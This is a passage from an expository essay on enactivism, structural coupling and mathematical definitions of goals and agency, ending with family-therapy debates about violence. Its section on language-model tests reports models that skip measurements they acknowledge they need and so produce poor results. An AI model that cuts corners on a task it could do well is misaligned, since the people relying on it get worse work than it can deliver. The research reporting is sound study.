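Because nobody had programmed Bittorio to detect odd sequences, Varela and his co-authors concluded that the ring itself selects what is significant from a random world. They called this a minimal kind of interpretation, though they denied that it was enough for the ring to experience anything. But a retractable pen also ends up in a different state after an odd number of clicks, and few people would say that odd numbers matter to the pen. Varela also chose both the rule and how events affect the cells, even if he did not set out to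 build a recogniser.

Bittorio is also an odd example for anyone who denies instructive interactions. An arriving 0 sets the cell to 0 whatever its previous state, so the cell copies its input at that moment. The ring's structure determines what happens next, but the outside event specifies the starting state.

Bittorio also does not show a system coming to fit its medium. The medium is random, so it has no regularities to fit. The ring does not affect the medium, and no event can destroy the ring.

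### Everything that can happen to a glider

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, used a system that can be destroyed, the glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a cellular automaton on a flat grid, where every cell has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five on-cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

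In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer treated the glider as a toy model of an autopoietic system. The on-cells keep the pattern going only if the cells around them are off, so Beer counted those off-cells as the glider's boundary. A glider alternates between two shapes, a wedge and a rocket. With rotations and mirror images, it has 16 possible states.

Outside the boundary lie 24 cells that can affect the glider at the next step. Each can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried them all on both shapes. Some 16,683,428 destroy the glider whichever shape it has, and the other 93,788 leave a glider of at least one shape intact. They fall into six classes, which Beer named by colour:

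| Class | Shape that survives it | Number of surroundings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | None; the glider carries on |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | It stays a wedge for another step and keeps its direction |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | It reverses direction |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | It reverses direction |
| Grey | Rocket | 15,456 | None; the glider carries on |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | It stays a rocket and turns a corner |

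The black and grey classes share 1,148 surroundings, which is why the column adds up to more than 93,788.

Beer also showed why each class has the members it does. In a brown change, for example, one cell has to stay off although three of its neighbours inside the glider are on. Exactly three live neighbours would turn it on, so a particular cell outside the glider must be on to make four. By similar reasoning, seven of the 24 outside cells are fixed, six others are limited to four combinations and eleven are free, so the class has 4 × 2¹¹, or 8,192, members.

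These results strongly support the claim that outside influences work through a system's structure. A blue perturbation slightly alters the course of a wedge but destroys a rocket. The six classes also follow from the grid's rules and what it takes for a glider to continue, and they don't match any kind of object a person would see in the grid.

The same results count against the claim that the outside specifies nothing. Beer found that a sequence of at most four perturbations can take a glider from any of its 16 states to any other, so somebody who could set the surroundings at every step could steer it among those states as they liked. If they chose equally often among the four classes of surroundings that a wedge can survive, the surroundings would have a causal specificity of 2 bits for the wedge's next state. If they set the 24 cells at random, the specificity would be only about 0.05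 bits, because nearly every choice would destroy the wedge.

### Gliders that shape their surroundings

In an undisturbed Game of Life, a glider's surroundings follow the same rules as the glider, and the two affect each other. Beer therefore set the 24 surrounding cells only once, rather than at each step, left the rest of the grid empty and let the game run. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, it survives only 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten.

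This shows how a fit can arise without instruction. After ten steps, every remaining glider is in compatible surroundings because the incompatible pairs have disappeared. No glider was given a description of its surroundings or contains one. Gliders can also form without being placed by hand. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer started from random patterns and studied how the number of gliders changes as they form, persist and break up.

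But this is structural coupling only in the broad 1988 sense, in which anything that still exists is coupled to its medium. After the second step, the surroundings no longer altered the course of any surviving glider, and each flew on as it would in empty space. The glider also has no slowly changing part that could accumulate the effects of experience, apart from its position and which of the 16 states it is in.

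Beer found that the state of a coupled glider preserved complete information about which classes of perturbation it had encountered. When an experimenter imposed the perturbations instead, different histories soon led to the same state, and some of the information was lost. Beer warned that the first result would not hold in every environment, but it gives an exact sense in which a structure-determined system can carry information about its past encounters.

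Adding the next layer of 32 surrounding cells brings the number of arrangements to 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. That is too many to search completely, so Beer examined only a sample. In *Bittorio revisited* (2020), Beer used grids small enough to analyse completely. Beer could then work out every life that a glider could have on these grids from the constraints that the glider and its environment place on each other.

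Gaul's (2025) thesis *Biological Organisation and Viability*, which Beer supervised, extended the method to automata with much larger neighbourhoods and to one in continuous space. In one automaton, where each cell's next state depends on a block of 121 cells, the perturbations that a flashing pattern called a blinker can survive fall into three classes.

### Does a glider have anything at stake?

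Beer thought the glider raised a difficulty for Di Paolo's argument that self-production alone makes nothing better or worse for a system while it survives. A glider's state affects what it can survive next. In its wedge form it can survive 72,440 surroundings, but in its rocket form only 22,496, so the wedge is arguably better off. Beer concluded that a system's ordinary dynamics might be enough for adaptivity, without a special process.

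That may be true of some systems, but the glider does not show it. In empty space it alternates between wedge and rocket at every step, whatever dangers lie ahead. Di Paolo's condition requires a system to detect that it is getting closer to destruction and correct its course, which the glider has no way to do.

The glider's lack of goals is also weak evidence about richer systems. Green Tea Press' *Think Complexity* explains that the Game of Life can in theory compute anything that a computer can, so someone with enough patience could build a pattern on the same grid that works like a thermostat. This pattern would follow the same rules as a glider but contain a control system. One therefore cannot infer from a world's rules or its simplest patterns that nothing in it has a goal.

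Beer presents such models as a way to sharpen intuitions and find a theory's weak points. Varela was also cautious, and wrote in 1997 that simulations ["can only be a help, not a reconstitution"](Varela).

### Mathematics for enactivists

A glider has no separate senses and muscles. In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) offered a more general framework that includes both. They started from enactivist principles, one of which is that the brain does not contain representations with content. Their basic object is a set of states with transitions between them, where each transition is labelled with a sensation and a movement. The same kind of object can describe a body, a brain or an environment, and joining two such objects gives another of the same kind.

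Their central idea, sufficiency, resembles Ashby's test for whether a list of variables amounts to a state. A way of classifying situations is sufficient if the present class and the next movement always determine the next class. Suppose a robot walks clockwise round a corridor of six places, with lamps at the first and fourth, and can sense only whether a place is lit. The classes "lit" and "dark" are not sufficient, because a dark place can lead to either a lit place or another dark one. Splitting the dark places into those just after a lamp and those just before one makes the classification sufficient, with three classes for six places.

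Weinstein and his co-authors proved that every classification has exactly one coarsest refinement that is sufficient. This refinement depends on both the robot and the corridor. If the robot could tell a red lamp from a blue one, the same corridor would have six classes instead of three. This dependence gives a precise meaning to the enactivist idea that an organism brings forth its world, without implying that the robot creates the corridor.

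The theorem does not explain how a robot would come to use these classes, since the mathematician works them out from a complete view of the robot and corridor. The framework can also include goals. It defines a sensor as strategically sufficient for a set of states if the agent could in principle use the sensor to reach them. In this case there may be several minimal solutions, which the paper compares to different adaptations to the same demands.

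In *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, Weinstein (2025) wrote that enactivist ideas still lacked a rigorous mathematical theory. In the standard model, the description of the environment depends on the agent's body, so giving the agent another limb means starting again. Weinstein proposed describing agent and environment separately and combining their effects wherever they share a variable, as one adds the forces on a ball.

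Weinstein's example of a good fit is an imaginary four-armed octopus whose arms are as thick as its beak, its only hard part. It pushes its arms into holes in a wall, and if an arm goes in far enough to bend on the other side, the bending triggers the animal to pull itself through. It needs no internal picture of the hole or calculation of its own size, because any hole that fits an arm also fits the beak. But the bending still carries information about the hole, and the animal gets through because its response depends on that information.

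### Structural coupling as anticipation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) thought that organisms act on predictions. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) explain that, in Rosen's theory, an organism responds to the future state its internal model predicts, so the future does not literally act on the present. They add that enactivists can explain anticipation without an internal model, for example by an organism's coupling to rhythms in its environment.

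Soto-Astorga and Letelier (2026), in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, try to unite Rosen's theory with Maturana's. They argue that structural coupling is the history by which an organism becomes an anticipatory system. They match the parts of the two theories as follows:

| In Rosen's theory | In the organism |
|---|---|
| The predictive model | The regulatory and signalling subnetwork |
| The encoding of outside conditions | The parts involved in perception |
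| The effectors | The parts involved in action |
| The part that the model influences | The organism's current structure |
| The system that the model predicts | The medium, or something in it |
| The property that the model preserves | The organism's organisation |

The subnetwork must run faster than the medium changes to count as a predictive model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier point out that signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, whereas the relevant outside conditions change over minutes to hours or longer.

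To show that a subnetwork predicts its medium, we need evidence that its present state corresponds to the medium's later state. A fast response is not enough, since a thermometer responds faster than the seasons change but does not forecast winter. There is evidence of this kind of prediction in the bacterium *E. coli*, which usually meets lactose in the gut before another sugar, maltose. In 2009 Amir Mitchell, Yitzhak Pilpel and colleagues reported that lactose partly switches on the bacterium's genes for using maltose. After hundreds of generations in the laboratory with lactose but no maltose, this early response had weakened or disappeared, so a lineage's history can remove an anticipatory response as well as create one.

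Soto-Astorga and Letelier also change Rosen's theory in one important respect. Rosen compared a prediction with what an independent world went on to do, but organisms partly make the conditions they meet. Early photosynthetic bacteria, for example, filled the air with the oxygen on which later organisms came to depend. They therefore replace accurate prediction with a loop:

s(t + h) = σ(μ(π(s(t)), m(t)))

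Here s(t) is the organism's internal signal and m(t) is the state of the medium. The function π gives the organism's action, μ gives the effect of that action on the medium, and σ gives the signal that the changed medium produces a time h later. Coupling succeeds when the loop settles into a stable pattern that preserves the organism.

A footpath shows how such a loop can settle. Hikers follow a path because the grass is worn, and their feet keep it worn. Suppose that if a share s of hikers use the path one month, a share 0.2 + 0.6s use it the next. Whether everyone or nobody uses it at first, the share approaches one half, the only value that stays the same from one month to the next.

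But a river and its bed also form a loop of this kind, since water runs where the bed is deepest and deepens it further, so a stable loop alone does not show anticipation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier acknowledge that mathematicians don't yet know when their loop has stable solutions. They take the survival of organisms as proof that solutions exist, but survival proves this only if organisms work as the equation describes.

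They also contrast organisms with language models, which they call merely reactive because their future states follow from past states and fixed parameters. But in Maturana's theory, a cell's next state also follows from its present structure and whatever affects it. Their requirement that a model help preserve the organism that has it distinguishes organisms from language models more clearly, much as precariousness does for enactivists.

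The regulatory subnetwork is the most awkward part of the synthesis. Soto-Astorga and Letelier agree with Maturana that regulation belongs to the observer's description. They apply this to the table of probabilities an observer might use to summarise an organism's behaviour, and insist that the subnetwork behind the table is a real dynamical system. But they also say that the subnetwork selects actions and protects the organism before a disturbance reaches its core. This is what Ashby meant by a good regulator, and it is a claim about what part of the organism does. If "regulatory" were only an observer's word, they would need another way to identify which of a cell's many fast reactions make up the model.

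## Mathematical tests for goals, agency and control

Several researchers have tried to define regulation, agency and having a goal precisely enough to calculate whether a system qualifies. Anyone who uses such a definition still has to choose the system's boundaries, which variables to measure and which goal to test. If those choices alone determined the result, that would support Maturana's claim that goals exist only in an observer's description. But if the same choices led to different results for different systems, the result would depend partly on the systems themselves.

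### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. They called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimised the outcome's entropy, or uncertainty in bits. A house with two heaters illustrates the idea. The entries are indoor temperatures:

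| Weather | Electric heater | Gas heater | No heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 30 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

A regulator that heats the house only in cold weather keeps it at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. It can use the electric heater every time or toss a coin to choose between that heater and another. Both methods work equally well, but only the first follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each kind of weather. The coin toss adds unnecessary complexity. Conant and Ashby proved that a good regulator without such complexity follows a fixed rule, and they called it a model of the system.

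The title claims much more than the proof shows. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof establishes only that some good regulators are models. It also uses "model" in a very weak sense. A regulator that always gave the same response would count as a model of the weather if that response produced the same outcome in all weathers. And because entropy measures only how constant the outcome is, a regulator that kept the house at 45 degrees would count as just as good as one that kept it at 20.

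According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's exact state and that chance plays no part. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model, but their theorem does not show this.

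### What a thermostat can be said to believe

Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem, for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once inside.

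Suppose that a room warms by 1 degree a minute with the heater on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. With the same thermostat settings as before, on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, the heater and room go round a loop:

on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

If the observer counts 19 to 21 degrees as success, these four combinations form a regulating set. The observer can attribute a "belief" to the thermostat in each state by listing the temperatures that go with that state. When the heater is on, the attributed belief is that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21.

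These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for a minute would expect 20 or 21. A reading of 21 would tell them which it was. It would also turn the heater off, and the belief given to the thermostat when the heater is off includes 21. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always give every good regulator beliefs that change consistently with what it senses, and according to which it is always meeting its goal.

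The beliefs assigned to the thermostat depend on the observer. An observer who accepts any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees can choose a larger regulating set, and then assigns the same thermostat, when its heater is on, only the belief that the room is from 18 to 21 degrees. But if someone jams the heater on, the room warms past 22 degrees from any starting point, so no regulating set exists and no choice of beliefs can make the jammed thermostat a good regulator for that goal.

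The definition is still very permissive. Virgo and colleagues point out that a doorstop qualifies, although it has only one state and therefore only one belief, unlike a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The definition treats agent and environment alike, so one could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat. It therefore does not capture what Powers meant by control, which is a large difference between the effects of a reference signal and a disturbance. It also does not require a distinct subsystem like the ones biologists have found in bacteria.

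### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, the engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that carries two metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle follows from ordinary mechanics:

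cos θ = g ÷ (L × ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, L the length of the arms and ω the speed of rotation. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34° when they turn 60 times a minute, and at about 53° when they turn 70 times a minute.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something without representing it. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a valve setting. The governor does none of this in separate steps, because the engine, balls and valve continuously affect one another.

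In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg described the same device as making predictions. They assigned the governor a model of a steam engine and derived equations in which the governor's movements reduce its prediction errors. They thought this model belonged to the observer, and did not conclude that the governor contains it. They also warned that such a description may explain little, because almost any system can be described this way.

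*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes systems that have a model from those that merely are one in an observer's eyes, and places the governor in the second group. It suggests crediting a system with having a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. The governor fails this test because the mechanical equations already predict what it does. But it still controls the engine. If someone ties the governor's balls together, the engine will race when its load drops, however people describe the governor. Control therefore doesn't require a model in any demanding sense.

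### A goal for every behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, as when a chess player says that a program wants to protect its queen. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) expressed a simplified version mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, with proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They assume that an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imaginary environment in which those responses give the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. This "teleo-environment" represents both the system's beliefs and its goals.

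McGregor and colleagues proved that every system, agent or not, has a teleo-environment. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, an observer can imagine a world in which any departure from that behaviour ruins the system's chances forever. A stone lying still, for example, is doing the best it can in a world where moving would be disastrous. They also proved that a behaviour can be the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it involves no chance. If turning left or right at random is optimal, always turning left must be just as good.

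Behaviour alone doesn't separate what a system believes from what it wants, because even a system with a sensible goal can act as though it held odd beliefs. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once in two steps. Its first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to room X. Otherwise the step fails and takes it to room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. In the second step, button A succeeds only in X and button B only in Y. Pressing A gives a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while pressing B gives 100%. The best system therefore presses B, as though it were certain of being in Y, even though it has a 90% chance of being in X.

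These results are the strongest mathematical support for Maturana's view of goals. If an observer may attribute any goal to a system, saying that it has a goal rules nothing out. But saying that the stone wants to do exactly what it does adds nothing to a record of its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions of goals are more useful than others and that their framework cannot yet rank them.

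### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett thought that people are justified in attributing goals when doing so helps them predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, which they called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among n options, with natural logarithms:

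MEG = (highest average of log p(a) for any β) − log(1/n)

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × U) over all the options)

U(a) is how well option a serves the supposed goal on average, and p(a) is the predicted probability that the system will choose it. β represents how strictly the system pursues the goal. The system chooses at random when β is zero and always takes the best option when β is very high. The average covers the choices the system actually makes.

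MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end equally often. The mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The best value of β is log 2, or about 0.69, which predicts that the mouse will head for the cheese 80% of the time.
2. The average log-probability of its choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.
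3. Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69.
4. MEG is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because the measure also counts systematic avoidance as goal-directed.

A second observer might think the mouse wants to be at the left end. The mouse goes left half the time, so this goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss and scores 0. Both observers chose a goal for the mouse, but only the first observer's goal predicts what it does.

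The choice of variables still matters. If the goal can be about the actions themselves, every system without randomness gets the maximum score, just as every such system is optimal for some teleo-environment. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by testing goals about results, such as getting cheese. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as they made the agent move more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. A low score can also mean that nobody tested the right goal.

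In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind is objective. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece or just to stop being hungry. If two mice watch and respond to each other, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

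They are right that one experiment leaves many goals open, but an experimenter can run another. Feeding the mouse beforehand would help distinguish hunger from a liking for cheese. These classifiers could not find the networks' goals in the raw weights, but the networks may still have had definite tasks, since testing each network on examples from both tasks should soon reveal which one it had learned.

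### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that determining whether a system is an agent requires first making several choices, which together form a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency, mostly from an enactivist definition, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings. Engineers can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network or only its last layers, and the program's best strategy depends on which they choose. But two engineers who draw different boundaries are asking about different systems, so both can be right.

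An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird that flaps its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Whether a causal analysis identifies an agent depends on which variables it includes, and an analysis without the ball might treat the wall as the source of its own collapse. One reason to include the ball is that stopping it in mid-swing would keep the wall standing.

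Abel and colleagues argue that goals depend on a frame because almost anything can seem to have a goal. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20. If every outcome satisfies a goal equally well, any behaviour fits it. McGregor and colleagues found this same problem. Experiments can reduce it, since a lit match under the sensor will change the output of a working thermostat but not of the broken one.

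The remaining condition is that an agent adapts. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of response counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Ashby's distinction between a change in a machine's state and a change in its way of behaving largely resolves this case. Two observers can agree about every change in the machine and disagree only about which changes to call adaptation.

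Abel and colleagues are right that statements about agency depend on a frame, but they go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at rest relative to a passenger, but if it hits the buffers, it does so in both frames. Similarly, whatever an observer supposes about the mouse, the cheese helps to predict its movements and the left end of the corridor does not.

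The claim "this system has a goal" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the system, the goal, the variables and how well the goal must predict the system's behaviour. Once these are specified, the system's behaviour determines whether the claim is true. This supports a modest version of Maturana's view, in which observers choose the terms of the description but not whether it succeeds. The comparison with physics still makes theories of agency seem more precise than they are. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or worked out how to choose between them.

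### Plasticity and empowerment

In a second paper, many of the same researchers proposed measures that do not mention goals. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define empowerment as the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes, and plasticity as the influence of its observations on what it later does. Causal specificity measures how closely one effect follows one cause, but these measures cover a whole history of influence in both directions. They extend a quantity called directed information:

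I(X → Y) = sum over i of I(X₁ … Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures, in bits, how much the X sequence so far helps to predict the next Y when the earlier Ys are already known. For plasticity, X is the observations and Y is the actions. For empowerment, the two are swapped.

A heating timer has zero plasticity because the weather does not affect what it does. Any system would also score zero if nothing outside it specified its behaviour. A thermostat in changeable weather scores above zero.

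An agent's observations are its environment's actions, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. If Alice has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, and Bob has more to respond to.

Abel and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot have the greatest possible plasticity and empowerment over the same period. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In a simplified version, the mouse sets the lever to on or off at random. The light then either obeys the lever or follows a coin toss:

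| How often the light obeys the lever | Influence of the mouse on the light | What the light can tell the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A light that is either on or off can carry only 1 bit at a time, so any information the mouse contributes reduces how much it can learn from the light. The last column is an upper limit on plasticity, because the mouse might ignore the light.

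In an environment without randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because its past actions determine what it will observe. In perfectly steady weather, a thermostat would score zero even though the warmth of the room makes it switch. If someone opened a window at random moments, the score would rise above zero. Plasticity therefore measures only the influence of what is new to the agent, and a score of zero does not prove that the outside has no effect.

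Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both measures are above zero. A thermostat in changeable weather would qualify, so this definition won't satisfy enactivists who want an agent's goals to be its own. Empowerment may still be useful when nobody knows an agent's goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) derives a bound under which high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward across many goals, if the agent tends to choose better actions more often. Empowerment would then measure how well an agent could pursue goals in general, but it wouldn't show that the agent has any particular goal.

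### Tests on language models

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They tested each model on the parts of a task, calculated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual result:

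goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

A model that builds a 17-centimetre tower scores 0.75 if random choices would give 14 centimetres and full use of its abilities would give 18.

In tests in March and April 2025, eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic typed commands to stack three to five blocks. Measurements of the blocks were unreliable, so a careful model would repeat them. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat.

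The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models themselves. These models are several generations old, so the results do not show how current ones would do. Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following another goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

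Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for signs of a goal. They gave the model text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. But a key that opened nothing sometimes distracted it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys are useful in games.

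They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions had about 70% of the squares right and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so some mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some of these mistakes would be right by chance even on an unrelated grid.

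Finding a map in the model's activity does not prove that the model uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's move only when they did it in all layers at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. They did not find a part that sets where the model is heading in the way that the lac repressor, which biologists can alter on its own, affects which genes a bacterium uses.

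## Attempts to steer families and societies

In the 1980s some family therapists and legal scholars began to treat Maturana's claim as practical advice. If nothing outside a system can specify what happens in it, a therapist cannot make a family change and a government cannot direct an economy. The outcomes of therapy and economic policy are therefore evidence about the claim. They are harder to interpret than the evidence from embryos or bacteria, because nobody can rerun the history of a family or an economy.

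### From directing families to perturbing them

Family therapists treat one person's problem as part of a pattern among relatives. In the 1960s and 1970s, many of them told families what to do. In strategic therapy, which Jay Haley made famous, the therapist planned a change and set tasks to bring it about. For example, the therapist might tell a couple who argued every evening to argue at a fixed hour. If they ignored the task, the therapist called this resistance.

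In "Understanding Bateson and Maturana" (1985), the American psychologist Paul Dell argued that a therapist can perturb a family but cannot instruct it, because the family's own structure determines what it does with the therapist's words. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whose ideas had shaped family therapy, had already denied that one part of a system can have one-way control over the rest, and Dell thought Maturana supplied the biological reason. On Dell's view, a couple who ignore a task set by their therapist are responding in the only way their structure allows, rather than resisting.

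Other therapists were moving in the same direction. Lynn Hoffman's "Beyond Power and Control" (1985) proposed a therapy in which therapists count themselves as part of what they observe. In Milan, Luigi Boscolo and Gianfranco Cecchin relied on circular questions, such as asking a girl, "Who worries most when your brother refuses to eat?" In Norway, Tom Andersen had colleagues who were watching a session discuss it in front of the family, and the family then commented on the discussion. These therapists offered several interpretations and let the family decide whether to use them.

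Some of Maturana's followers went further. Fell, Russell and Stewart wrote that his biology rules out the possibility that conversation "could ever be instructive". Taken literally, this is false of much that people say in a clinic. If a receptionist tells a family to come on Tuesday at four, they usually do, and if she had said Thursday at ten, they would have come then. Telling a father to be more affectionate has a much less predictable result, so Dell's advice suits that kind of request better than it suits making an appointment.

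A randomised trial by Stewart Agras, James Lock and colleagues (2014) came close to comparing direction with perturbation. They assigned 164 adolescents with anorexia to one of two family therapies. In one, the therapist urged the parents to take charge of their child's eating until the child regained weight. In the other, the therapist explored the family's relationships and beliefs and did not press for weight gain.

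| | Parents take charge of eating | Therapist explores relationships |
|---|---|---|
| In remission at the end of treatment | 33.1% | 25.3% |
| In remission a year later | 40.7% | 39.0% |

Neither difference in remission was statistically significant, but patients in the first group gained weight faster early on and spent fewer days in hospital. Telling a family what to do can evidently change what happens to it, at least for a while. The result also gives Dell some support, because the less directive therapy did about as well in the end. Even the directive therapists left parents to work out how to get their child to eat. Because every family received one of the two therapies, the trial cannot show how many patients would have recovered without either.

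### Violence and responsibility

Therapists who deny one-way control face a difficulty when a husband beats his wife. Feminists had questioned family therapy well before Dell. In a 1978 article, reproduced in the resource packet *A Feminist approach to family therapy* (2017), Rachel Hare-Mustin asked what feminism demands of a therapy that works through the family, the institution many feminists held most responsible for keeping women in their roles.

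Michele Bograd (1984) applied the criticism to violence. A circular account of a marriage might describe a husband who shouts, a wife who withdraws, and a husband who then feels ignored and hits her, which makes her withdraw further. Bograd objected that such accounts spread responsibility over both partners and leave out the difference in power between men and women.

Defenders replied in two ways. *An Ecosystemic View of Family Violence* (1989) accepted that therapists must not blame the victim, but warned against simply blaming the "victimizer" instead, because both kinds of blame separate two people whose behaviour is connected. The other reply, which Dell made in 1989 by distinguishing explanation from experience, was that causation and responsibility are different questions. *systemic view of violence* (2008), a blog post, says that a therapist may prefer a systemic explanation but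 must remember that the suffering is real and that clients may find the analysis "unfair, unacceptable, and even inhuman". Mc.Conaghy and Cottone, in *La perspectiva sistémica de la violencia*, similarly argue that systems theory describes nature, which is amoral and in which all causality is circular, whereas most people see the world from a personal perspective.

The second reply is right about responsibility. An unlocked door may be one cause of a burglary, but the burglar is still to blame. The reply does not show that all causality in a family is circular, which is a factual claim and may be wrong. Neil Jacobson, John Gottman and colleagues (1994) asked couples with a violent husband to describe their violent arguments. In their accounts, nothing the wife did stopped the husband's violence once it had begun. His violence escalated whether or not she was violent, while hers escalated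 only in response to his violence or emotional abuse. These are recollections, not experiments, but they describe a loop in which one partner has far more influence than the other.

Part of the quarrel came from the word "linear". *Beyond linearity and circularity* (1992), written in answer to feminist theorists, separates three meanings: that an effect is proportional to its cause, that influence runs one way, and that one event comes before another. A therapist can deny that effects are proportional to causes without denying that influence runs one way. The article also uses Bateson's distinction between physical force and information. The effect of an insult depends heavily on who hears it, but a hard enough punch breaks almost anybody's nose. The structure of the person affected matters in both cases, as Maturana would insist, but it gives almost no protection against the punch.

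How a therapist explains violence also affects safety. A therapist who regards it as a pattern between two people is likely to see them together, and what a woman says in the session may lead her partner to beat her again at home.

### Luhmann's society without people

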